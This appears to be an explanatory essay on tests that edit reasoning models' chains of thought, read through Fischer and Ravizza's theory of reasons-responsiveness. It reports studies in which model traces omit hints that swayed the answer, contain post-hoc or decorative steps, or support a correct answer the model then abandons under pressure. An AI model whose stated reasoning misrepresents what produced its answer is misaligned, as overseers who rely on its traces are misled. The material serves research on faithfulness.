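# Do reasoning models respond to reasons? Tests that edit a model's chain of thought

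## Reasoning traces and how researchers edit them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it gives its final answer. Each chain of thought is called a trace. In it, the model restates the problem, tries a calculation, and sometimes goes back and tries another. In an edit test, researchers cut a trace short, plant an error in it, reword it, or change the premises it starts from, and then check whether the final answer changes.

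Philosophers ask a similar question about people. To judge whether a person acted for a reason, they consider what that person would have done if the reason had been absent or different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility on this idea. Researchers who run edit tests usually speak instead of "faithfulness", meaning how far a trace represents the process that produced the answer, or "robustness", meaning how well the answer holds up when the trace is disturbed. Treating their results as evidence about responsiveness to reasons is a philosophical step beyond what most of them set out to measure, and whether that step is fair depends on the details of the experiments.

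### How a trace comes before an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens; at zero, the software always picks the most likely one. A reasoning model generates its trace this way and then its answer, so each token of the answer depends on everything before it, including the question and the trace.

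von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reserve the name for models that reinforcement learning has trained to write long chains of thought, and for models trained to imitate the output of these. The traces can be very long. On ten hard mathematics problems, the mid-sized model that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied wrote 144 sentences on average.

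A reasoning model computes its answer after writing the trace, with both the question and the trace in view, but this order does not show that the trace produced the answer. The model may get the answer from the question alone, without using the trace, much as a pupil who knows a result by heart can still write working above it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic study from which several of the standard edits come, already assumed that order does not establish cause. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the moment when a model's internal states settle on an answer with the moment when the trace states it. In nine models the two moments often differed, and the most common mismatch was a trace that continued after the answer had settled. The part of the trace written before the answer settled may still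 have produced it, which is one reason researchers edit traces as well as watch them.

### Five edits to one sum

Suppose a model is asked what a customer pays for six pens at £4 each with a £5 voucher. Its trace has three steps: six pens at £4 cost £24; the voucher takes off £5; so the customer pays £24 − £5 = £19. The model then gives £19 as its final answer.

In *truncation*, the researcher deletes every step after the first and asks for the answer. If the model now answers £24, the deleted steps affected its answer. If it still answers £19, it can reach that answer without them, perhaps by subtracting without writing the subtraction down, or perhaps because it never needed the trace.

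A *planted error* changes the first step to "six pens at £4 cost £26". A model that builds on this step answers £21. If the model answers £19, it has either corrected the figure or ignored it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

A *paraphrase* keeps the content but changes the words, as in "half a dozen pens at four pounds apiece come to twenty-four pounds". If accuracy falls, the model's answers depended on something in the original wording besides its meaning.

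With *filler text*, the researcher replaces the whole trace with a row of dots. Each extra token gives the model some extra computation, so the dots keep that benefit but remove the content. The researcher then has to compare the result with the model's answer when it has no trace, because a model that can reach £19 without a trace or dots will also give that answer with the dots.

A *changed premise* alters the problem itself. For example, the pens might now cost £5, which makes the right answer £25. The researcher can then let the model write a new trace or keep the old one, which conflicts with the new question because it leads to £19. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) does something close to keeping the old trace. It takes traces that a model wrote when the question included a hint and places them under the same question without the hint. Some changes of premise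 should not affect the answer. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edits logic puzzles without changing their solutions, as if the customer had bought pencils instead of pens.

A good reasoner would keep answering £19 under the first four edits, as long as it can still see the question. Only the fifth edit, a relevant change of premise, gives it a reason to answer differently. This matters when testing whether a model responds to reasons, because a model that never changes its answer can do very well on the first four edits and very badly on the fifth.

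### Choices that decide what a result means

After the edit, the researcher can either force an answer with no further reasoning or allow resumed reasoning, in which the model continues the trace from the edited point and then answers. Bogdan and colleagues tried both. To force answers, they stopped each trace after every sentence in turn and appended the opening of a final answer, a hundred times per sentence. For resumed reasoning, they let the model continue, again a hundred times, and compared runs that kept a given sentence with runs that had something different in its place. Forced answers shifted most at sentences that carry out a calculation, whereas with resumed reasoning the influential sentences were those that set a plan or expressed uncertainty. The pens example suggests why. If the model is forced to answer after "£24", it may well answer £24, which makes the subtraction look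 decisive, even though the model would have subtracted in nearly every run if allowed to continue.

Resumed reasoning has the opposite weakness, because the model can correct the edited step. This makes it better for studying correction but worse for testing whether an answer depended on a particular step. Forcing an answer also doesn't simply reveal one the model already held. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), discussing its own method of extracting answers from finished text, calls a forced continuation a new elicitation and "not a passive read-out".

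The effect of an edit also depends on its position in the trace. Von Recum and colleagues applied seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, an invented fact and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia, at points from 10% to 90% of the way through a trace. They found that early edits harmed the final answer more than late ones. By the time of a late edit, the trace may already contain the result. If it contains "£19", for example, the model can still copy that figure after a researcher changes the price of the pens in the first step.

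Researchers then need replacement text. Von Recum and colleagues had another language model write the edits that needed to fit their context. In *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote entire flawed arguments, and the experimenters put each of the 7,186 that passed screening at the start of another model's trace. Text is on-policy if the model would plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues prefer to draw replacements from the model's own continuations so that the text is on-policy. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models have only a slight ability to detect edits, and detect them about equally well in their own traces and in those of other models. This offers only limited reassurance about inserted text, because unfamiliar text might alter a model's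 behaviour even when the model cannot identify it as foreign.

Finally, studies differ in how many outputs they sample. Han and colleagues set the temperature to zero and took one output per condition, which makes the result repeatable but shows only one of the many continuations the model might have produced. von Recum and colleagues sampled eight continuations of each edited trace and counted an answer as robust if at least five were correct. The number of samples needed depends on how much the continuations vary. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured this variation for models deciding whether to refuse a request, using 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of continuations that end in refusal. This quantity is 0 when all the continuations agree and 1 when they split evenly. It was below 0.2 once a fifth of the trace was in place, and a value of 0.2 means that about one continuation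 in twenty goes against the majority. Continuations can vary far more in mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the same quantity, with q as the share of correct answers, is at least 0.75 at the start of the trace.

### The baseline

Because sampling is random, a model's answer can change even when nobody has edited its trace. Suppose a model answers £19 in 90% of unedited runs and £24 in the other 10%. Two unedited runs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In general, if pₖ is the share of runs that end in answer k, the chance that two runs differ is 1 − Σpₖ². So if 18% of the answers differ from the original after an edit, that is no evidence that the edit had any effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) deals with this by comparing rates. Three models answered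 each of 50 queries 100 times with their traces unedited, and another 100 times with each type of hint inserted in the trace.

Repeated sampling does not control for the fact that a model may react to any change of wording, whatever its content. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, a difference well within chance, so the first figure alone does not show sensitivity to gender. They propose comparing the edit of interest with a harmless edit that alters a similar share of the tokens. With this comparison, they still found a clear gender bias on a task of guessing occupations from biographies. They edited prompts rather than traces, but the same argument applies to edited traces.

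*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) applies such a control inside the trace. It studies an agent, a model that issues commands to a computer, whose trace records whether a file is locked. The experimenters altered that record and tracked a score for the file's state. For one model, the score averaged 8.8 with the trace untouched, 8.3 after a harmless edit, and 2.5 after the edit to the lock record. Yet the decision whether to move the file hardly ever changed. Editing one statement leaves in place the conclusions the model had already drawn from it. In one case, the edited trace listed a file as unlocked but later still named a different file as the only unlocked one.

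A control edit may not be harmless. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including wrong steps. The paraphrasing reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt, with words such as "wait", from about 15% to about 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style.

### Why the subjects are mostly open models

Most of this work uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A researcher who runs such a model controls all the text it continues from, and so can put anything into the trace. Providers of closed models usually prevent this. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation for its Claude models, users never receive the raw trace. They get at most a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they cannot edit. From Claude 4.6 onwards, they also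 cannot write the opening of the model's reply. OpenAI also withholds its models' reasoning text and gives developers only encrypted items to pass back.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the restrictions are meant to stop other developers from training their own models on Claude's reasoning. With the newest Claude models, a user who changes the earlier messages but keeps the trace gets an error, so outsiders cannot put a new premise before an old trace. They can still change the premise and start afresh. Han and colleagues tried to get around the restrictions on closed models by supplying the planted reasoning in the conversation, but the models often treated it as something the user had said. A company can edit the traces of its own models, as Lanham and colleagues did.

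### Dependence, faithfulness and good reasons

An edit whose effect exceeds the baseline shows that the answer depends on the trace. It does not show that the trace accurately describes the process that produced the answer, or that the system responds to good reasons.

Macar and colleagues used hints to show that a model's answer can depend on a trace that omits what influenced it. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, drew the model towards a wrong option, and for each they took a trace that never mentioned the hint. As they placed more of the trace under the question without the hint, the model chose the wrong option more often. A model can also give an answer that its trace does not support. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put models under adversarial pressure to abandon correct answers, and in about half of the cases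 where Qwen3-32B first gave way, its trace still supported the correct answer. For arithmetic word problems the figure was 32%, presumably because the answer is itself the last step of the working, so the two are less likely to differ.

Responding to good reasons is different from depending on a trace or having a faithful one. The model that accepts the planted £26 and answers £21 depends on its trace, and the trace may accurately record how it got there, but the model has followed a bad reason. Han and colleagues would still count it as faithful, since their measure deliberately leaves out correctness. Correct answers don't prove good reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems of the familiar kind without writing a single valid trace, though they may have done some useful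 computation that they didn't write down. To learn whether a system responds to good reasons, researchers have to know what the same process would answer as the reasons vary. A system that does respond to them would answer £25 if the pens cost £5, £14 if the voucher is worth £10, and still £19 if the pens are blue.

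## Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsiveness to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza set out their theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They adopt as a working hypothesis the view that to be morally responsible is to be a fit target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and for praise and blame. A person can be responsible in this sense for something that earns neither praise nor blame, such as going to a basketball game.

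### Guidance control

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two cars to distinguish two kinds of control. The first car works properly, and its driver turns right but could have turned left. The second car has a steering fault that its driver doesn't know about. If the driver had tried to go any other way, the car would have swung to the right exactly as it actually did. The fault has no effect, because the driver only tries to turn right. Both drivers guide their cars to the right, and Fischer calls this guidance control. A driver whose sneeze sent the car to the right would not have it. The first driver also has regulative control, the power to take the car somewhere else. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

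On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008, *A Problem for Guidance Control*). Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the action comes about. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and direct electrical stimulation of the brain is another.

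Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the mechanism responds to reasons, not whether the person does, because something that played no part in an action may still have made any other action impossible. Examples are the faulty steering and the idle device in Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, which would have forced a choice had the person wavered. Fischer and Ravizza leave such things out and consider how the process that actually operated would respond to different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this isn't arbitrary, because only some features of the agent caused the action, so only their dispositions matter. Fischer (2006) argues in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that facts about imagined cases are relevant only because they help to specify the dispositions of what actually happened.

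Holding the mechanism fixed also prevents people from getting credit for a process they didn't use. Fischer (2021), in *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna*, the Polish translation of a 1987 essay, describes a man whom a hypnotist has primed to hit whoever is nearby when the telephone rings. He would strike however strong his reasons not to. Deliberation did not produce the blow, though he may deliberate very well on other days.

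The definition also requires the mechanism to be the agent's own. Fischer denies that people would be responsible for the results of a process that someone secretly installed in them through brain stimulation, even if it responded to reasons very well. A mechanism becomes a person's own when the person "takes responsibility" for acting from it. Fischer quotes three conditions for this from the book. People must see their choices as having effects in the world, they must accept that they are fair targets of attitudes such as resentment, and they must base this view of themselves on evidence in an appropriate way. Most people acquire these beliefs as they grow up.

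The second condition has an awkward consequence for someone like Phil, a character imagined by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Phil acts and cares about others much as anyone does, but has become convinced that nobody is really responsible for anything. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, this belief means that he isn't responsible for what he does. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza defended this verdict by comparing Phil to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. Neither man, they argued, regards what happens as an exercise of his own freedom. By 2006, Fischer was willing to consider dropping the second condition and keeping the other two.

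### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza assess how well a mechanism responds to reasons by imagining situations in which the same mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do something else. These can be called test cases. A mechanism may fail a test case because the agent does not recognise the reason, recognises it but does not choose accordingly, or chooses accordingly but does not carry out the choice. The first is a failure of receptivity and the other two are failures of reactivity.

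A mechanism is *strongly* reasons-responsive if, were it to operate when there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose to do otherwise because of it, and do so. In the 1987 essay, Fischer tests this only in the cases most like the actual situation. He thinks strong responsiveness is sufficient for responsibility but not necessary. Suppose he deliberates normally and goes to a basketball game, with good reason to go. In the most similar case where he had sufficient reason to stay at home, the reason would have been a manuscript deadline, and he knows he would have been weak-willed and gone anyway. His mechanism isn't strongly responsive, yet going to the game seems a free action for which he is responsible. Similarly, if he steals a book knowing that it is wrong and that he will be caught, he has sufficient reason not to steal it but fails to act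 on that reason. A theory that required strong responsiveness would excuse him, along with everyone else who knowingly does wrong.

A mechanism is *weakly* reasons-responsive if there is at least one test case, however remote, in which the agent recognises the sufficient reason and does otherwise. The basketball fan easily meets this standard because he would stay at home if the ticket cost a thousand dollars. Fischer accepted the standard in 1987, but by the time of the book, he and Ravizza had concluded that it was too lenient because a single test case might be very odd. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who could resist his urge to steal only if a teenager in the café next door happened to be reading a particular novel. The shoplifter is weakly responsive, but it is hard to believe that this makes him responsible for stealing.

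Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns, and adding more test cases of the same kind does not solve it. In a 2005 article, Michael McKenna illustrates this with Edwina, who would refuse to help Edward if he were wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song, or smelled of garlic. She now responds to several supposed reasons, but they make no more sense together than one of them did alone.

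Fischer and Ravizza (1998, ch. 3) call the middle grade *moderate* reasons-responsiveness. It deals with the problem by treating receptivity and reactivity separately. They argue that responsibility requires more in recognising reasons than in reacting to them. A mechanism is moderately responsive if it is at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral.

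Receptivity is regular when the test cases in which the agent recognises the reason form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would recognise that $5 million is too much to pay, but not that $6 million is. Anyone who understood why $5 million was too much would see that $6 million was too. Fischer and Ravizza describe the requirement in similar terms, saying that the agent must see how reasons fit together, why one is stronger than another, and why a reason stronger than a sufficient one must itself be sufficient.

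Fischer and Ravizza propose judging the pattern through an imaginary interview. A third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations and tries to make sense of the answers, given the agent's preferences, values and beliefs. The agent may have unusual tastes, but the pattern must be minimally grounded in reality. McKenna notes that the interviewer must be sane and reasonable. The pattern doesn't have to be perfect, since everyone makes mistakes, and they leave the necessary degree of regularity to judgement.

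### Why they require less reactivity

Reactivity requires only one test case in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza require less for reactivity than for receptivity because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. They don't make the same claim about receptivity. They seem to think that recognising a reason depends on understanding that particular reason, so recognising one is little evidence that the agent would recognise another, whereas turning a recognised reason into action is a single power that a person either has or lacks.

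The claim is about what the mechanism *can* do, and a person who can react to a reason may still find it very difficult. This is how the theory accounts for weakness of will. The book thief knows that he should not steal, and he would put the book back if, say, a police officer were standing beside him. He therefore has the power to act on what he knows, and his failure to use it does not excuse him. The shoplifter with the strange pattern also reacts to something, but he does not meet the theory's requirement for receptivity.

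### Objections to the conditions

Mele argued that people can meet the reactivity condition without being responsible. His example is Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and stays at home on the day of his daughter's wedding. Fred is even more afraid of fire than of going out, so if the house had been on fire, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. There is therefore a test case in which he reacts to a sufficient reason, which is all that weak reactivity requires. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home when it would take something so frightening to get him out, provided he isn't responsible for the phobia itself.

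Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible but would not blame him. His fear is strong but not irresistible, and they want to distinguish him from someone whose urge really is irresistible or whose brain another person is manipulating. They add that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help determine how much blame someone deserves. This makes the example somewhat less damaging to their theory. But their reply also relies on the claim that someone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason. Without that claim, the fire would show only that Fred can respond to fires. Someone who doubts the claim will see Fred as a counterexample to it.

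Many critics do doubt it, and Fischer has not insisted on it. In 2006 he was open to a stronger condition with "spheres of responsiveness", under which reacting only to a very extreme reason might not be enough for responsibility, though he admitted that the borders of the spheres could be hard to specify. In a 2010 footnote, he wrote that he could give up the claim if necessary and keep his main conclusions. McKenna suggests making reactivity just strong enough to defeat objections like Mele's while keeping it weaker than receptivity, but he also reports Mele's remark that it would be hard to say how much weaker. It therefore seems unwise to rely heavily on the original single-case condition, even though the book uses it.

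Todd and Tognazzini direct their objection at receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise that yours is a reason not to slap you. He therefore recognises reasons in many test cases and acts on them in at least one, so his mechanism appears to be moderately responsive. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

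Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's pattern is too odd to count as understandable. Todd and Tognazzini answer that this would excuse too much, because if the mechanism fails the test, Tony isn't responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows why he shouldn't.

They consider three repairs. The first is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason can also recognise every other. That would make Tony's case impossible, but people clearly can recognise some reasons and not others. The second limits the claim to reasons of the same type. This has some appeal, because if a friend admits that he should have kept a promise to Jim but professes not to see why a promise to Jill matters, we suspect him of being stubborn or dishonest. But the objection returns if Tony cannot recognise a whole type of reason, such as pain, and pain is the only reason against what he does. Todd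 and Tognazzini prefer the third repair, which adds the condition that there must be some situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. This deals with Tony's case, but the condition requires only one success, so a person who would recognise the reason on one occasion in a thousand would also meet it.

All these conditions depend on being able to tell when two cases involve the same mechanism. Mele's example works if Fred, when he flees a fire in panic, is using the same mechanism as when he decides whether to attend a wedding. If the mechanisms are different, his response to the fire doesn't show why he stayed at home, and the example fails. A mechanism described in enough detail to include Fred's exact state of mind that morning would operate in almost no other case, while one described as broadly as "Fred's brain" would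 cover nearly everything he does.

Fischer holds that people have reliable intuitions about at least the clear cases. Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as he actually was at the time, would have responded to a suitable pattern of reasons. Fischer found the idea attractive but suspected that the difficulty would return, since someone would have to say which features belong to the agent "as he actually was". Carolina Sartorio's alternative, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also does without mechanisms. She counts the absence of reasons to do otherwise among the actual causes of an action, so a person who stays at home does so partly because nobody has called for help. None of these proposals gives a general rule for counting mechanisms, so anyone who applies the theory has to describe the process in question and defend that description.

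### What an edit test would have to show

Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns actions and moral responsibility. Applying it to a model's answers extends it, and using it as a standard for reflection extends it further, since they did not offer moderate responsiveness as a definition of reflection. Some parts of the theory don't carry over. The answer to a sum about pens need not involve moral reasons, and a model that answers £19 has not obviously "taken responsibility" for anything. So passing every test below would not make a model a fit target for praise or blame. Receptivity, reactivity, and the practice of holding the mechanism fixed still apply. A model running at temperature zero always gives the same answer to the same text, but this does not count against it, because Fischer holds that guidance control is compatible with determinism and depends on how the answer would vary with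 the reasons.

In an edit test, receptivity means noticing a consideration that bears on the answer, whether it is a good reason for changing course or a flaw in a step of the trace. Reactivity means giving the answer that this consideration supports. Suppose a researcher takes the question about six pens at £4 each and adds that the £5 voucher has expired, which changes the right answer from £19 to £24. In 100 runs, the model's trace mentions the expiry 80 times, and 60 of those runs end in £24. The other 40 runs all end in £19. The model noticed the reason in 80% of runs and acted on it in 75% of the runs where it noticed. A second model mentions the expiry in only 60 runs but answers £24 in all of them. Both models are right 60% of the time, so a researcher who records only final answers cannot distinguish them. Yet all of the second model's errors come from failing to notice the expiry,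 while half of the first model's come from noticing it and failing to act on it.

A trace is imperfect evidence that a model noticed a reason, because it can omit what influenced the answer. Fischer and Ravizza's interview has a similar weakness, since people can give sensible answers about hypothetical prices and then behave quite differently at the ticket office. Still, a trace that mentions the expiry and an answer that changes accordingly are better evidence together than either is alone.

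One success is even weaker evidence of responsiveness in a model than in a person, because random sampling gives almost any answer some chance of appearing. Fischer and Ravizza's definition excludes chance successes by requiring the agent to do otherwise *for that reason*. In an edit test, the corresponding evidence is that the model answers £24 more often than it does in the baseline.

The test also needs many edits, because regular receptivity is a pattern. The researcher could raise the price of the pens, double the voucher, or make it valid only on purchases above some minimum. The pens cost £24 before the discount, so a minimum of either £30 or £60 rules out the voucher. A model that identifies the problem at £30 but applies the voucher at £60 has the same gap in its understanding as the concert-goer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. An average score over all the edits could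 easily hide this gap. Grouping the edits by the reason they introduce, and ordering each group by the strength of that reason, would reveal it.

Tony's case adds the requirement that the researcher vary the consideration that mattered to the answer under examination. A model might respond correctly to every change of price but never to a condition on a voucher. If the original answer depended on the voucher, success with prices is irrelevant, just as Tony's concern for Jessica is irrelevant when he slaps you. The researcher also has to vary the relevant consideration often enough to rule out a lucky success.

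Fischer and Ravizza's definitions apply only to situations in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, so they do not directly cover a process that also changes course without such a reason. An imaginary interviewer would presumably find such a process hard to understand, but in an edit test it is better to check for it separately, with edits that should not change the answer. If a model answered £24 when the voucher had expired, and also when the pens became pencils at the same price, it would be reacting to the presence of an edit rather than to the reason.

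The result of a test also depends on what counts as the mechanism. If the mechanism is the whole process of writing a trace and answering from it, a researcher who changes the question and lets the model begin again leaves that process intact. Forcing an answer cuts the process short, and the answer may come from a different mechanism, as a person's snap reply may differ from their considered one. Bogdan and colleagues found that forced answers and resumed reasoning identified different sentences as influential, which is some reason to be careful about treating results from one as evidence about the other. Inserting text may also change the mechanism, because the model then continues from something that its own process might never have produced.

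Answers also probably should not get the leniency that Fischer and Ravizza allow to actions. They required so little reactivity because people often see what they should do and fail to do it. Models sometimes do something similar, stating a wrong answer under pressure while the trace still supports the correct one. But a thief who takes a book against his better judgement has still reached that judgement, whereas a model that works out that the voucher has expired and still answers £19 has failed at the task for which it was reasoning. Weak reactivity therefore looks like too low a standard for judging whether a model's reasoning governs its answers, even setting aside the case of Fred.

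Most edits state the new consideration outright, and recognising a stated reason may be easier than thinking of one. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses research on autism that bears on this difference. Peterson and Bowler asked participants what would have happened if some event had not occurred, and also where a character with a false belief would look for an object. Among those who got the first question right, 44% of the autistic participants passed the false-belief task, compared with 76% of the control group. Peterson and Bowler suggested that the first question describes the alternative situation, whereas the second requires people to work it out themselves. Grant, Riggs and Boucher later found that autistic children did better when the story stated the false belief explicitly. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* uses these results to argue that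 a person could satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for certain actions. The results also suggest a harder edit for models, one where the model must infer the reason. Instead of stating that the voucher is invalid, the researcher could describe it as an offer for new customers and mention elsewhere in the question that the buyer has shopped there for years.

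## The view that an answer which survives edits did not come from the reasoning

A manager gives two reasons for hiring a candidate, a glowing reference and a degree in statistics. A colleague then discovers that the reference describes someone else and that the degree is in history. If the manager still wants to hire the candidate just as much, we would naturally conclude that neither reason had much to do with the choice. By the same argument, if a researcher removes or corrupts the reasons in a model's chain of thought and the answer stays the same, those reasons did not produce the answer.

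If a step in the reasoning produced the answer, removing only that step should change the answer at least sometimes. An answer that survives one edit proves little, because the researcher may have picked an unimportant step. The case is much stronger when the answer stays the same both when every step is removed and when steps contradict it. The obvious explanation is then that the model could already produce the answer without the trace and would have given it whatever the trace contained.

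### The original experiments

Lanham and colleagues turned this argument into a method in 2023. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. The model reasoned because the prompt told it to think step by step, so it was not a reasoning model in today's sense. Its traces averaged four sentences. The researchers sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, including algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination (LogiQA) and school science questions (ARC Easy).

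Two tests, truncation and planted errors, looked for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already settled. The truncation test asked the model for its answer with none of the trace, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. In the planted-error test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the main model continued from there. One question asked what share of an imaginary people own at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own four or more. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer of 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

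The other two edits test whether a trace helps for some reason besides its stated content. Rows of dots, some as long as the longest trace for the question, did not raise accuracy above the level reached with no trace, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. In the paraphrasing test, a model that had not seen the question reworded the trace's opening sentences, and the main model continued from them. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, so the useful information was probably not hidden in the choice of words. This result does not necessarily apply to reasoning models, since von Recum and colleagues later found that paraphrasing lowered those models' accuracy.

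Lanham and colleagues summarised the results for truncation and planted errors with a score called the area over the curve. For truncation, the curve plots how often the model still gives its original answer against the share of the trace it keeps, both from 0 to 1, and the score is the area above it. The score is 0 if no cut changes the answer, and it rises towards 1 as more cuts do. For example, a model with a four-sentence trace might give its original answer 40% of the time with no sentences, 50% with one, 60% with two, 80% with three, and always with all four. Joining these points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.65 below the curve, so the score is 0.35. The researchers then averaged the scores across trace lengths, giving more weight to the common lengths.

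| Task | Score for truncation | Score for planted errors | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

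On AQuA, writing a trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy, the model kept its answer after almost any change the researchers made to the trace. It also got 96% of those questions right without a trace, so it very plausibly had the answers before writing one.

The LogiQA results show that a trace can affect answers without improving them. LogiQA's scores are the second highest in the table, yet the traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so they must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Planted errors also scored higher than truncation on every task. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because the model samples a fresh continuation only after a planted error.

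Lanham and colleagues then tested whether other models relied more on their traces by comparing answers with and without a trace across models of increasing size. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models below 13 billion gained little or no accuracy from their traces. The researchers also set addition problems, varying the difficulty by changing how many numbers the model had to add. On these problems, larger models relied less on the trace, and reliance also fell as the sums became easier. Whether a trace is idle therefore depends on the model as well as the task, since one model may need the working for a sum that another can do unaided.

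Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) tried to make models rely more on their reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, they had models break a question into subquestions and answer those. Lanham and colleagues report that this improved results on both truncation and planted errors, but warn that such reasoning may still be post-hoc. The methods in both papers are still in use, but as evidence about models the papers are now mainly of historical interest, since reasoning models write much longer traces and are trained differently.

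### Scoring the steps of current models

A score for a whole task does not show which sentences affected the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised a "True-Thinking Score" for individual steps, and have applied it to models released in 2026.

They start from the answer that the model gives after its complete trace, which they call y\*. To score a step, they stop the trace immediately after it, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model assigns to y\*. They do this under four conditions. The step can be in its original form, s, or in an altered form, s′. The earlier steps, or context, can also be in their original form, C, or an altered form, C′. Altering a step normally means adding or subtracting up to 3 from the numbers in it. If the step under test contains no numbers, they delete it instead. The score combines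 two differences:

Necessity = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

Sufficiency = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity measures how much a step matters when the earlier steps are sound. Sufficiency measures how much the step can move the model toward its answer when the earlier steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues ignore whether these scores are positive or negative because a step that misleads the model influences it just as much as one that helps.

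Suppose the trace about the pens ends with the check "£19 plus the £5 voucher makes £24, as it should." With the earlier steps intact, the model gives £19 a probability of 0.98 when the check is correct and 0.97 when a researcher has altered its numbers. Necessity is 0.01, because the earlier steps had already determined the answer. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10, so sufficiency is 0.50. The overall score is 0.255. A researcher who measured necessity alone would have concluded that the check had almost no effect.

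Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which means that altering it shifts the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two contexts. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the eight models. A few steps had most of the influence. In a 7-billion-parameter model working on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

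Most of the near-idle steps were intermediate calculations, but some looked like second thoughts. In one trace, a model calculates that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", and recalculates it to more decimal places. Every sentence of the second calculation scored below 0.005.

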